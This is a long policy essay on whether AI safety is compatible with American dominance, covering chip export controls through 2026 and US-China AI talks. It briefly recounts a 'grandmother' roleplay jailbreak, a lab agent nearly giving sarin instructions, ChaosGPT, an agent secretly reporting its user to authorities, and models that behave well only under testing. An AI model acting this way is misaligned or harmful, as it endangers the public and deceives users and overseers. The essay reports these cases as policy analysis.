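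The history of generic drugs points to a weakness in the argument. A safety standard creates trust in every product that meets it, including foreign ones. Once a regulator has approved two versions of the same pill, buyers have no safety reason to prefer the American one, so they choose the cheaper one. High standards may well have made the whole industry bigger without keeping it in America. Similarly, if a Chinese AI model passed the same official tests as an American one, the tests would help to sell both.

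China's own experience suggests that stricter rules need not hold an industry back. Its drug regulator began a major reform in 2015, before the biotech industry's rise. ChinaTalk's *Innovation and AI in China's Biotech Sector* reports that 85 percent of applications failed or were withdrawn in the first round of audits, but that the regulator also hired more than 600 people and cleared a backlog of 20,000 applications within two years. Because the regulator became stricter and faster at the same time, nobody can say how much of the later growth came from the strictness. The case fits Flournoy's advice about hiring testers.

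### The conflict between security and openness

Protecting models from theft has the clearest benefit for national security, and Matheny argued for it repeatedly. It also helps prevent catastrophes in general, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. Security measures that keep out Chinese intelligence will usually keep out terrorists too.

A competitor with only a customer account can still copy a well-guarded model's abilities through distillation. China also narrowed the gap partly through its own research. Security probably slows rivals by some months, which is useful, but it cannot preserve a lead on its own.

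Security also conflicts with the hope that American products will spread fastest. Matheny wanted the government to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain level of ability. Chinese companies gained users abroad by sharing theirs. An American company that followed Matheny's advice would give up one of the main advantages that draw people to Qwen, and would make it a little more likely that China sets the standard for the world's AI, as Sankar feared. The restriction may still be worthwhile, at least for the most dangerous models, but supporters of "safe and dominant" AI seldom mention this drawback.

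### A model that works well and could help make a pathogen

In April 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected an AI system to a hypothetical laboratory and asked it to "synthesize ibuprofen". It worked out the steps correctly, but it was also willing to write instructions for a chemical weapon from the First World War and for a date-rape drug. It nearly did the same for the nerve agent sarin, but stopped after it looked up the compound's history. The researchers thought a user could get around this check by changing the wording. Anderljung and Scharre opened their essay with this experiment, which shows that a system can do a task correctly and still be unsafe.

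That system was largely reliable in the ordinary sense, since it did what its users asked. The same skill produces painkillers and poisons, so improving it improves both. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine raises the same problem, but a pathogen, unlike a poison, can spread by itself.

Sometimes an AI system's unreliability is all that protects people from it. Anderljung and Scharre also described ChaosGPT, a bot that an anonymous tester instructed to destroy humanity. It would have been more dangerous if it had been more reliable, but it got stuck collecting facts about the largest nuclear bomb ever built and then announced its plans on Twitter.

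A company can make its model refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal that holds up under pressure is a kind of reliability. In 2023 refusals did not hold up well. One user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a grandmother who used to tell them as bedtime stories. Fixing this takes the same sort of adversarial testing that Sankar recommended, so some of the skills carry over between safety and reliability.

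The commercial incentive to make AI reliable does not extend to preventing catastrophic misuse. A customer who buys software that finds tanks wants it to work in snow, but almost no customer notices whether a chatbot would refuse to help a terrorist, and legitimate users may find the refusals annoying. Users told Toner, Xiao and Ding that XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that began at Microsoft, had become less useful over time, perhaps because of added guardrails. Those guardrails were political, but a biologist would have the same complaint about a model that won't discuss viruses.

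American pharmacies keep some cold medicines behind the counter because people can make methamphetamine from them. The rule protects the public, but it isn't a selling point because it makes the medicine less convenient for everyone with a cold. Approval by a drug regulator, by contrast, concerns whether the medicine works and is safe for the person who takes it. The comparison with regulated medicines therefore supports testing AI to protect its users much more directly than it supports testing to protect everyone else.

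The claim that safety is an advantage applies to some catastrophic risks and not others. It applies fairly well to military accidents, because an army suffers from its own malfunctions and so has a strong reason to prevent them. But that incentive is too weak when the damage would fall on other countries, or when an accident is so rare that no commander expects to see one.

The claim holds only partly for loss of control. Customers do not want a system that acts without their knowledge. Anderljung and Scharre's essay describes one that was supposed to look for tax fraud and tried to report its findings to the authorities on Twitter without telling its user. Developers who fix this will sell more. But a model that behaved well only while people were testing it would pass the tests and sell just as well, so the market rewards good behavior that customers can see.

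The claim mostly fails for the risk that AI will help someone make a weapon. Protection against theft is an advantage, and Washington has selfish reasons to insist on it. But a company that checks whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and withholds the model if it could, loses money and time to a competitor that never checks. Flournoy listed engineered pathogens among the risks of AI, but nearly all of her remedies concerned the Pentagon's own systems. People who want such checks on commercial models have to argue that they are worth the lost money and time, as Anderljung and Scharre did when they admitted that their rules would slow companies down.

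## Export controls as protection against catastrophe

Most safety measures that analysts proposed in 2023 would have slowed American AI developers or cost them money, but chip controls did almost neither. Nvidia lost Chinese customers, but OpenAI and Google could keep training models as before, while Chinese companies would find it harder to train dangerous ones. People who feared a catastrophe and people who feared China could therefore support the same policy without giving up much. Bill Drexel, who expected the first AI disaster to happen in China, approved of the controls for roughly this reason.

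### How chips connect to risk

The argument that chip controls reduce catastrophic risk has four steps:

1. The most dangerous models will be among the most capable, and training a highly capable model takes a huge amount of compute.
2. Developers can get that much compute only from thousands of specialized chips working together.
3. A few firms in the United States and allied countries make the chips, or the machines that produce them.
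4. Governments that control those firms' exports can refuse to sell chips, find out who is training what, and attach conditions to a sale.

The fourth step includes three powers that can conflict: refusing a sale, gathering information and attaching conditions. Refusing a sale keeps chips out of a country and protects the American lead, but the other two powers work only on buyers who keep buying. A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia chips has no reason to tell Washington what it is training, and if it finds a domestic supplier, American conditions no longer affect it. Someone who cares only about the lead will therefore nearly always prefer to refuse, while someone who cares about catastrophe might reasonably sell a few chips to see what the buyer does with them.

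The first step is the weakest. The drug-discovery system that designed chemical weapons was a small, specialized model, so a limit on large training runs would not have applied to it. A finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so chip controls do little to stop a terrorist who downloads one. The controls mainly affect governments and large companies that want to train their own models.

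### Matheny's written proposals

The most detailed early version of the plan came from Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the written testimony he submitted for the Senate hearing in April. He warned that AI lacks the "signatures" that help intelligence agencies tell benign uses from malicious ones. A data center that is training a chatbot looks much like one that is training a system to write cyber weapons. This helps explain why so much of his list concerns making people report what they are doing. He asked the Pentagon to take four sets of actions:

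- Make sure that its cybersecurity plans and red teams keep up with advances in AI such as the automated development of cyber weapons.
- Keep advanced AI away from bad actors, in four ways:
  - Keep tight limits on exports of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but grant licenses for harmless uses if the chips "can be remotely throttled".
  - Use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models.
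  - Require cloud companies with Pentagon contracts to check who their customers are, as banks do, before those customers train large models.
  - Require AI developers with Pentagon contracts to make similar checks and to protect large models from theft.
- Work with the intelligence agencies to learn much more about the companies and government bodies developing AI in adversary states, including their supplies of tools, materials and talent. Matheny suggested new partnerships with allies, universities and companies, and short stints in government for experts from industry.
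- Invest in "moon shots" for AI security. One was to build controls into chips that would stop anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards. The other was to find general methods for testing whether AI systems are safe and secure before their release.

Remote throttling, the most original idea on the list, would let the government approve chip sales to, say, a foreign hospital and slow the chips down later if they turned up in a weapons laboratory. That would ease the conflict between refusing a sale and keeping some influence over the buyer. But Matheny treated a closely related technology, controls built into the chip, as a long-term research project, so it is unclear how soon the government could have issued such licenses. Remote throttling also creates a security hole, and buyers have good reason to worry that others might learn to exploit it.

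Matheny suggested that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He offered these only as examples. A bit operation takes account of the length of the numbers in a calculation, so an operation on 16-bit numbers, the usual kind in AI training at the time, counts as 16 bit operations:

10²⁷ bit operations ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

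President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how many bits each number had. Matheny's threshold was therefore stricter for 16-bit training, at a little over 60 percent of the order's, and slightly looser for 8-bit training. The difference hardly mattered at first, because neither threshold would have required OpenAI to report the training of GPT-4, the most capable model of the day. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly addresses the weakness in the first step of the argument.

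Matheny's reporting threshold for clusters was far stricter than his threshold for training runs. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit operations a second, so 1,000 of them would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁷. A company would have had to report its chips long before it could finish a training run big enough to report. This makes sense if the goal is early warning, but the rule would also have covered many companies with no interest in frontier models.

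### Anderljung and Scharre's plan

Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre also began with chips in the plan they published in Foreign Affairs that August. They noted that only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied the equipment needed to make the most advanced chips. They wanted a registry of who owns advanced chips, so that a legitimate buyer could not quietly pass them on to a rogue state. But they thought that controlling access was "only half the regulatory battle". A developer legally entitled to buy chips could still build a dangerous model, and the government had no legal power to intervene.

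They therefore proposed licensing for frontier models trained on industrial-scale supercomputers, possibly by a new body in the Commerce or Energy Department. Developers would assess and report the risks before training, and the regulator could demand changes, such as better protection against theft. After training, developers would test whether the model had dangerous abilities and whether people could control it. The regulator would then examine the model with help from outside teams. It could allow a wide release, forbid any release or, in most cases, allow release with protections. It could also withdraw a model that later proved more dangerous than expected.

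Anderljung and Scharre expected these restrictions to work only for a time, because powerful AI would spread through theft and leaks, competitors' own chip-making machines, cheaper hardware, and more efficient training. Regulation would delay that spread, and governments had to use the delay to prepare. They wanted to bar companies that make DNA to order from shipping dangerous sequences to unauthorized customers. They also suggested that officials might have to check sewage and airports for new pathogens, and that security companies would need AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers used them.

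How much time could chip controls buy? Suppose that a country can get only a fraction *f* of the compute it needs to train a certain model today, and that better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor *g* every year. If its supply stays the same, it must wait

delay in years = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If *g* is 3, a country with half the compute it needs waits less than eight months, and one with a tenth of it waits about two years. These inputs are illustrative, and a country that keeps adding chips waits less. Even much tighter controls lengthen the delay slowly. That is a reason to take the second half of Anderljung and Scharre's plan seriously, because a year or two of delay does little for safety unless someone uses it.

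### The rules from 2023 to 2026

The October 2022 rule identified restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two mistakes in this approach. Manufacturers could understate the speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

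In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the speed test with a limit on "performance density", which aimed to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Exporters now needed licenses to export to more than 40 countries, and to any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the company itself was. The bureau's companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chip-making machines. In a later announcement, the bureau described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

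The same day, an analyst at CNAS defended the revision as essential if the United States was "to lead an AI-driven future". CNAS had a project on AI safety, but this argument was about American leadership in AI.

Chinese companies had also begun renting access to restricted chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the speech-recognition company iFlyTek used Nvidia's A100s this way, through third parties. The 2023 revision did not clearly forbid such rentals.

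In December 2024 the Biden administration added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* judged this consistent with the earlier rules' aim to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". The following month the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide system of licenses for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. American companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

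The new administration was less consistent about sales to China. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 Washington required a license for it, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators meanwhile summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such mechanism. Matheny's throttled chips would justifiably have raised the same suspicion.

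In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, officials began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments could not reduce the supply for American customers or exceed half the quantity sold to them. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips. There was also a 25 percent tariff.

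Washington could set terms for the first time since 2022, and it used that power mainly to protect American buyers and raise money. None of the conditions required a Chinese laboratory to test its models for dangerous abilities or report what it was training. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, warned in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help China develop better frontier models.

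In the end Beijing did more than Washington to limit the trade. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November pending permission to enter mainland China, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (2026), a Reuters report published by Republic World. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why.

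### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department released a rule on renting access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to export advanced chips to any foreign data center that will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already provide that much must get a license within 90 days. Officials will review applications case by case. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company whose supplier files reports. It narrows the ways Chinese designers can have advanced chips made abroad.

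The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or H200s would exceed it. That is close to Matheny's 1,000 chips, although he proposed only that companies report clusters of that size, wherever they were. At full speed, 758 of these chips would take almost 11 months to match GPT-4's training run, and the best models had moved well beyond GPT-4 by 2026. The rule therefore targets companies that train or run large models, and a smaller customer can still rent enough compute to use a model that someone else has trained.

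A chip supplier must now collect information about how a foreign data center screens its renters, including who owns them. If the data center won't provide the information, officials will presume that the supplier knew about any forbidden use. Matheny wanted the same customer check, but he would have imposed it through Pentagon contracts and on all customers. The rule reveals more about who rents the chips than about what they do with them.

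The rule has two gaps. Chips in an American data center have not been exported, so the rule does not prevent a Chinese company from renting compute inside the United States, as the National Law Review points out, though Washington can at least inspect those data centers. The second gap is legal. The bureau had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes. The bureau now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which gives data centers that relied on its earlier advice an obvious argument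 in court.

The rule also fits poorly with the H200 policy. A Chinese company that obtained 10,000 H200s under license has about 13 times as much compute as the rule lets a data center in Malaysia rent to Chinese customers without a license, which is 758 H200s. It is hard to argue that the smaller amount is a serious danger and the larger is not, though the difference may be defensible because officials had approved the buyer and knew nothing about the renters.

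### A careless ally and a careful rival

Chip controls can help prevent catastrophe and preserve the American lead in AI, so supporting them reveals little about which aim a person has in mind. Someone worried about catastrophe should want the same controls on a friendly country that trained powerful models carelessly, and should be willing to lift them from a rival that became very careful. Someone worried only about the lead should oppose both changes.

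| Measure | Would it reach a careless friend? | Would it spare a careful rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny's reporting proposal, 2023 | Yes, beginning with American companies | Does not address this |
| Anderljung and Scharre's licensing plan, 2023 | Yes, including American developers | Does not address this |
| Chip rule of October 2023 | Hardly, since officials presume approval outside the embargoed countries | No, since they presume denial for China |
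| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025, never enforced | Partly, through licenses worldwide | No |
| H200 licenses, 2026 | Does not apply | Eased for China, but not because of its safety record |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Yes, if the friend might pass chips or compute to China | Possibly, since officials decide case by case |

The analysts' proposals do better on this test than the government's rules. Matheny, Anderljung and Scharre all wanted Washington to monitor American developers too, whereas the official rules sort countries mainly by their relations with the United States. This is still true in 2026, although the rules also burden friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the new exemptions, but this restriction has nothing to do with how safely Israeli companies train models.

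Two pieces of evidence suggest that export controls are not meant simply to hold back the Chinese economy. The remote-access rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. These systems earn Chinese companies a great deal of money, so a government concerned only with holding back the economy would have little reason to exempt them, though lobbying could also explain the exemption. In June 2026, the White House also used export controls against an American company for the sake of safety when it shut down two Anthropic models.

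The bureau's reasons for the 2026 rule include two catastrophic risks, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, along with advanced conventional weapons, theft of algorithms and disinformation. All of these involve things a hostile government might do on purpose. Preventing accidents and loss of control would call for rules about how carefully people train and test models, which a rule based on the location of a company's headquarters can't provide.

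### Chinese chips and cheaper training

Beijing was encouraging its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave it a stronger reason to do so. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well below the 14- or 16-nanometer threshold in the American rules. The phone showed that SMIC could make such chips, but not how cheaply or in what numbers. Chinese suppliers have since won a large share of the country's AI chip market, as Kyle Chan told Congress. When the remote-access rule came out, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

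Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. A version of this argument should appeal to people worried about catastrophe, since Washington has no influence over a laboratory that uses only Chinese chips. But Beijing's refusal to let in 600,000 H200s suggests that more sales would not have kept China dependent for long. Beijing may have become so wary only because of four years of American restrictions, though, and the available evidence isn't enough to tell.

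The controls have probably slowed China, as Chan concluded. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting overseas data centers and another 7 percent through smuggling. If these figures are about right, renting was a much bigger gap in the controls, and a rule against it could matter more than any number of smuggling arrests. But the forecasts come from outside the industry, and smuggling is hard to measure. The effect of such a rule would also depend on enforcement in data centers that American officials do not run.

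More efficient training is a harder problem for this policy than smuggling, because better enforcement can't fix it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and a fifteenth of Matheny's threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary businesses, and eventually it would have to apply to nearly everyone or stop covering dangerous models. Chip controls are best suited to the newest and most expensive models, and they become less useful as those models' abilities take less compute to reproduce.

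It also matters what Washington did with any time the controls gained. Anderljung and Scharre wanted domestic licensing as well as export controls, but by late 2026 Congress had not created a licensing system for frontier models. The serious break-ins that became public that year involved American models, running on chips that export rules would not have kept from their developers.

### The effect on safety talks

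Chip controls may also make it harder to cooperate on the dangers they are supposed to reduce. The remote-access rule appeared days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and while the two governments were expecting to hold their first dialogue on AI safety. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026). The Business Times reported that the trade truce depended partly on an unspoken bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals.

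This drawback was foreseeable. When the 2023 rules came out, the research firm Rhodium Group warned in *All In* that Washington was betting it could manage China's reaction through diplomacy.

Export controls do not rule out talks, so the objection is easy to overstate. Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue in September 2026, after four years of chip controls. Its threats in November concerned trade and supply chains, and its commerce ministry also asked for consultation. A new restriction during a truce probably does more harm than an old one, because it suggests that Washington will not keep its side of a bargain.

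Some people would say the controls help negotiators by giving Washington something to trade. That works only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for safety commitments. It relaxed them for Nvidia's H200 chip after a trade summit and months of lobbying by the company, which showed Beijing that the controls were negotiable, but not that safety commitments would help to get them relaxed. Officials could still change this without a new law, because they will judge applications under the 2026 rule case by case. For instance, they could approve compute for a Chinese laboratory that let outsiders test whether its models could help people make biological weapons.

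## The proposal to negotiate limits with Beijing

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 October 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, proposed seeking China's agreement to limits on AI. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued that unconstrained AI was dangerous enough for governments to act at once, and that President Biden should discuss it with Xi Jinping the following month. Four days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls, which restrict China without its consent.

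Kissinger had been more pessimistic in 2019, when he told an audience at MIT that AI weapons might be harder to control than nuclear ones because countries would develop them in secret. "The other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons," he said, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). He and Allison never fully addressed that concern.

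### The nuclear precedents

Kissinger and Allison rejected three proposals: the six-month pause, which they attributed to Elon Musk; the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI; and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body. They thought all three repeated earlier nuclear proposals that had failed because leading states would have had to subordinate their sovereignty.

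Their main example was the Baruch Plan. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations to propose an international authority that alone would possess atomic weapons. The United States would share its nuclear secrets and hand over its bombs. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

The agreements that succeeded were narrower, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing while observing them. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere and limited missile defenses. Neither wanted other states to get nuclear weapons, so they backed the 1968 treaty against their spread. Each also feared that terrorists might steal a bomb from the other, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. Kissinger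 and Allison thought that Washington and Beijing could find similar shared interests in AI.

The Baruch Plan is a good argument against a world authority, but it is a poor one against a pause because governments can leave a pause. A closer precedent for a pause is the nuclear testing moratorium that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 without a treaty. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. But each side could detect most of the other's tests from abroad, which is not true of training runs.

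Kissinger and Allison also claimed that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Biological weapons are at least a partial exception, since President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser. But the Soviet Union's conduct supports their caution, because it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly built an enormous program.

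Some of the treaties they praised had already broken down. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs points out that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range weapons, in 2023. The institute still thought that reciprocity could make the AI race safer.

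### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison listed three differences:

- **Companies lead.** Governments built the bomb, but private firms are far ahead of governments in AI. The firms are competing so hard that they will give too little weight to national interests.
- **AI is digital.** Bombs are physical objects that inspectors can count. Advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and it is difficult to observe where anyone uses them.
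- **AI moves too fast for long negotiations.** Nuclear arms control took decades. They wanted restraints in place before machines set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years.

The strongest objection to their proposal is that AI is digital, which makes limits hard to verify. They themselves wrote that nuclear limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. Chips and data centers are physical, and they wanted American rules to track computing capacity, but they did not consider whether a treaty could do the same.

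They argued that the matter was urgent because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and compute to train the most sophisticated models. This gave the two countries "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines. By this reasoning, both would gain by keeping everyone else out.

That logic is harder to apply in 2026, when a pact against the spread of dangerous AI would require Beijing to restrict the open models that win its companies users abroad. In 2023 the American side would have had to give up at least as much, because Meta had released its Llama 2 model for download that July.

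### The steps they proposed

They wanted Biden and Xi to talk privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he assessed the risks of AI, how his country was preventing catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. The two leaders would then set up an unofficial advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others to prepare for the next round of talks.

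Formal negotiations would come later, at first among countries with advanced AI programs. The talks would produce an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In the United States, Kissinger and Allison wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.

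The IAEA takes much less sovereignty from its members than Baruch's authority would have, because it inspects nuclear facilities rather than owning them. But Marcus had also suggested a neutral international agency that spring, so Kissinger and Allison ended up closer to him than their dismissal implies. Both agencies would face the same difficulty, because nobody can measure a model's abilities during training the way IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium.

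### Which agreements need verification

The main objection to negotiating with Beijing is Jason Matheny's view that a verifiable international pause was close to impossible. This objection applies fully to a ban on large training runs but much less to the early steps Kissinger and Allison proposed, because two presidents can discuss their concerns without inspections.

Defense analysts were already working on the harder cases. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible because the technology was so widely available. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre looked instead for steps to improve the chances of later, more limited agreements.

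How much verification an agreement needs depends on the temptation to break it. Let *G* be what a country gains by cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *p* the chance of that happening. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a country would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheating to deter it. If the gain is a tenth of the loss, catching just over one case in 11 is enough. A training ban is especially hard to enforce because the obvious penalty for breaking it is that the other side starts training again. The cheater is then about where it would have been without the agreement, but with a head start. Because it loses almost nothing by being caught, inspectors would have to catch nearly all cheating unless the agreement added another punishment, such as trade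 sanctions.

| Agreement | What a country gains by breaking it secretly | Could the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Better models than its rival | Often not, since a satellite can find a data center but not see what it computes |
| Hotline for AI incidents | It avoids embarrassment and keeps its weaknesses secret | Sometimes, if the incident reaches the other country |
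| Exchange of safety methods | Little, since it can simply share less | Yes, by trying out the methods it receives |

A hotline can do some good even if neither side trusts the other. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and it needed no inspectors. When a hotline fails, it is usually because nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

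An AI hotline is also limited because governments can only pass on what they know. In 2026, American law did not generally require companies to report AI incidents, so Washington might learn of an escaped system at the same time as Beijing, or later. A domestic reporting rule would probably improve the hotline more than further negotiation with China would.

Exchanging safety methods is the easiest of the three to police, though not to agree on. A method that makes a chatbot more dependable may do the same for a weapon. A good test of whether a model can help build a pathogen contains a list of what a weapon-maker needs to know. If Americans taught Chinese laboratories to protect their models from theft, they would also be protecting those models from American spies. Methods for detecting when a model deceives its developers look like a better place to start, since neither government gains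 from the other being deceived.

### Suspicion and the chip controls

Americans who distrust the talks doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement, and they can cite the Soviet biological weapons program, which violated a treaty Moscow had signed. Chinese critics think Americans invoke safety to keep China behind, and they can cite the chip controls as evidence.

In Washington, the controls and the talks could seem like parts of the same plan. The Japan Times (2023) reported in May that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also intended the October 2022 controls to advance arms control. Denying the Chinese military the chips might slow its work on AI weapons, which would give governments time to agree on rules.

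Beijing had little reason to agree, because the United States was asking it to accept a handicap first and negotiate afterwards. The Baruch Plan had a similar flaw, because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system of international control was working, while the Soviets would have had none. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to Kissinger and Allison in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian think tank ASPI, called it "an unlikely proposition" that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing controls aimed at China.

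That is a strong objection to an ambitious treaty, but the chip controls did not stop the two governments from talking.

### Bletchley, Woodside and Geneva

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, over the objections of some British politicians. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China was not among the governments that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing new models.

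Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November, during the week of the Asia-Pacific summit, as Kissinger and Allison had suggested. They agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI and to restore military communications that China had cut off in August 2022. There is no sign that the essay caused the meeting or the agreements, since officials had spent months preparing for the meeting. Kissinger died two weeks after it. The two governments never formed the official advisory group, although Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, had begun meeting privately that October.

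The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and lasted a day. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi did reach one specific understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. Nobody can verify that the promise is being kept, but each leader has a selfish reason to keep it, because no president wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him.

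### The dialogue of 2026

The Trump administration restarted the talks through the Treasury. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described it as part of that month's trade negotiations. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold another exchange by November and to open a channel for AI incidents.

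Washington and Beijing described the arrangement somewhat differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's news flash *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and said its "next round" would be in November, whereas American officials spoke of November as the beginning. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would share or when the channel would open.

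Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is close to the shared interest that Kissinger and Allison had identified. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the talks to cover grading AI risks, reporting incidents, and bringing more countries into the discussion. It wanted deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. If Beijing adopted that position, it would be asking for a stricter hotline than Washington had described.

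On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been talks "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

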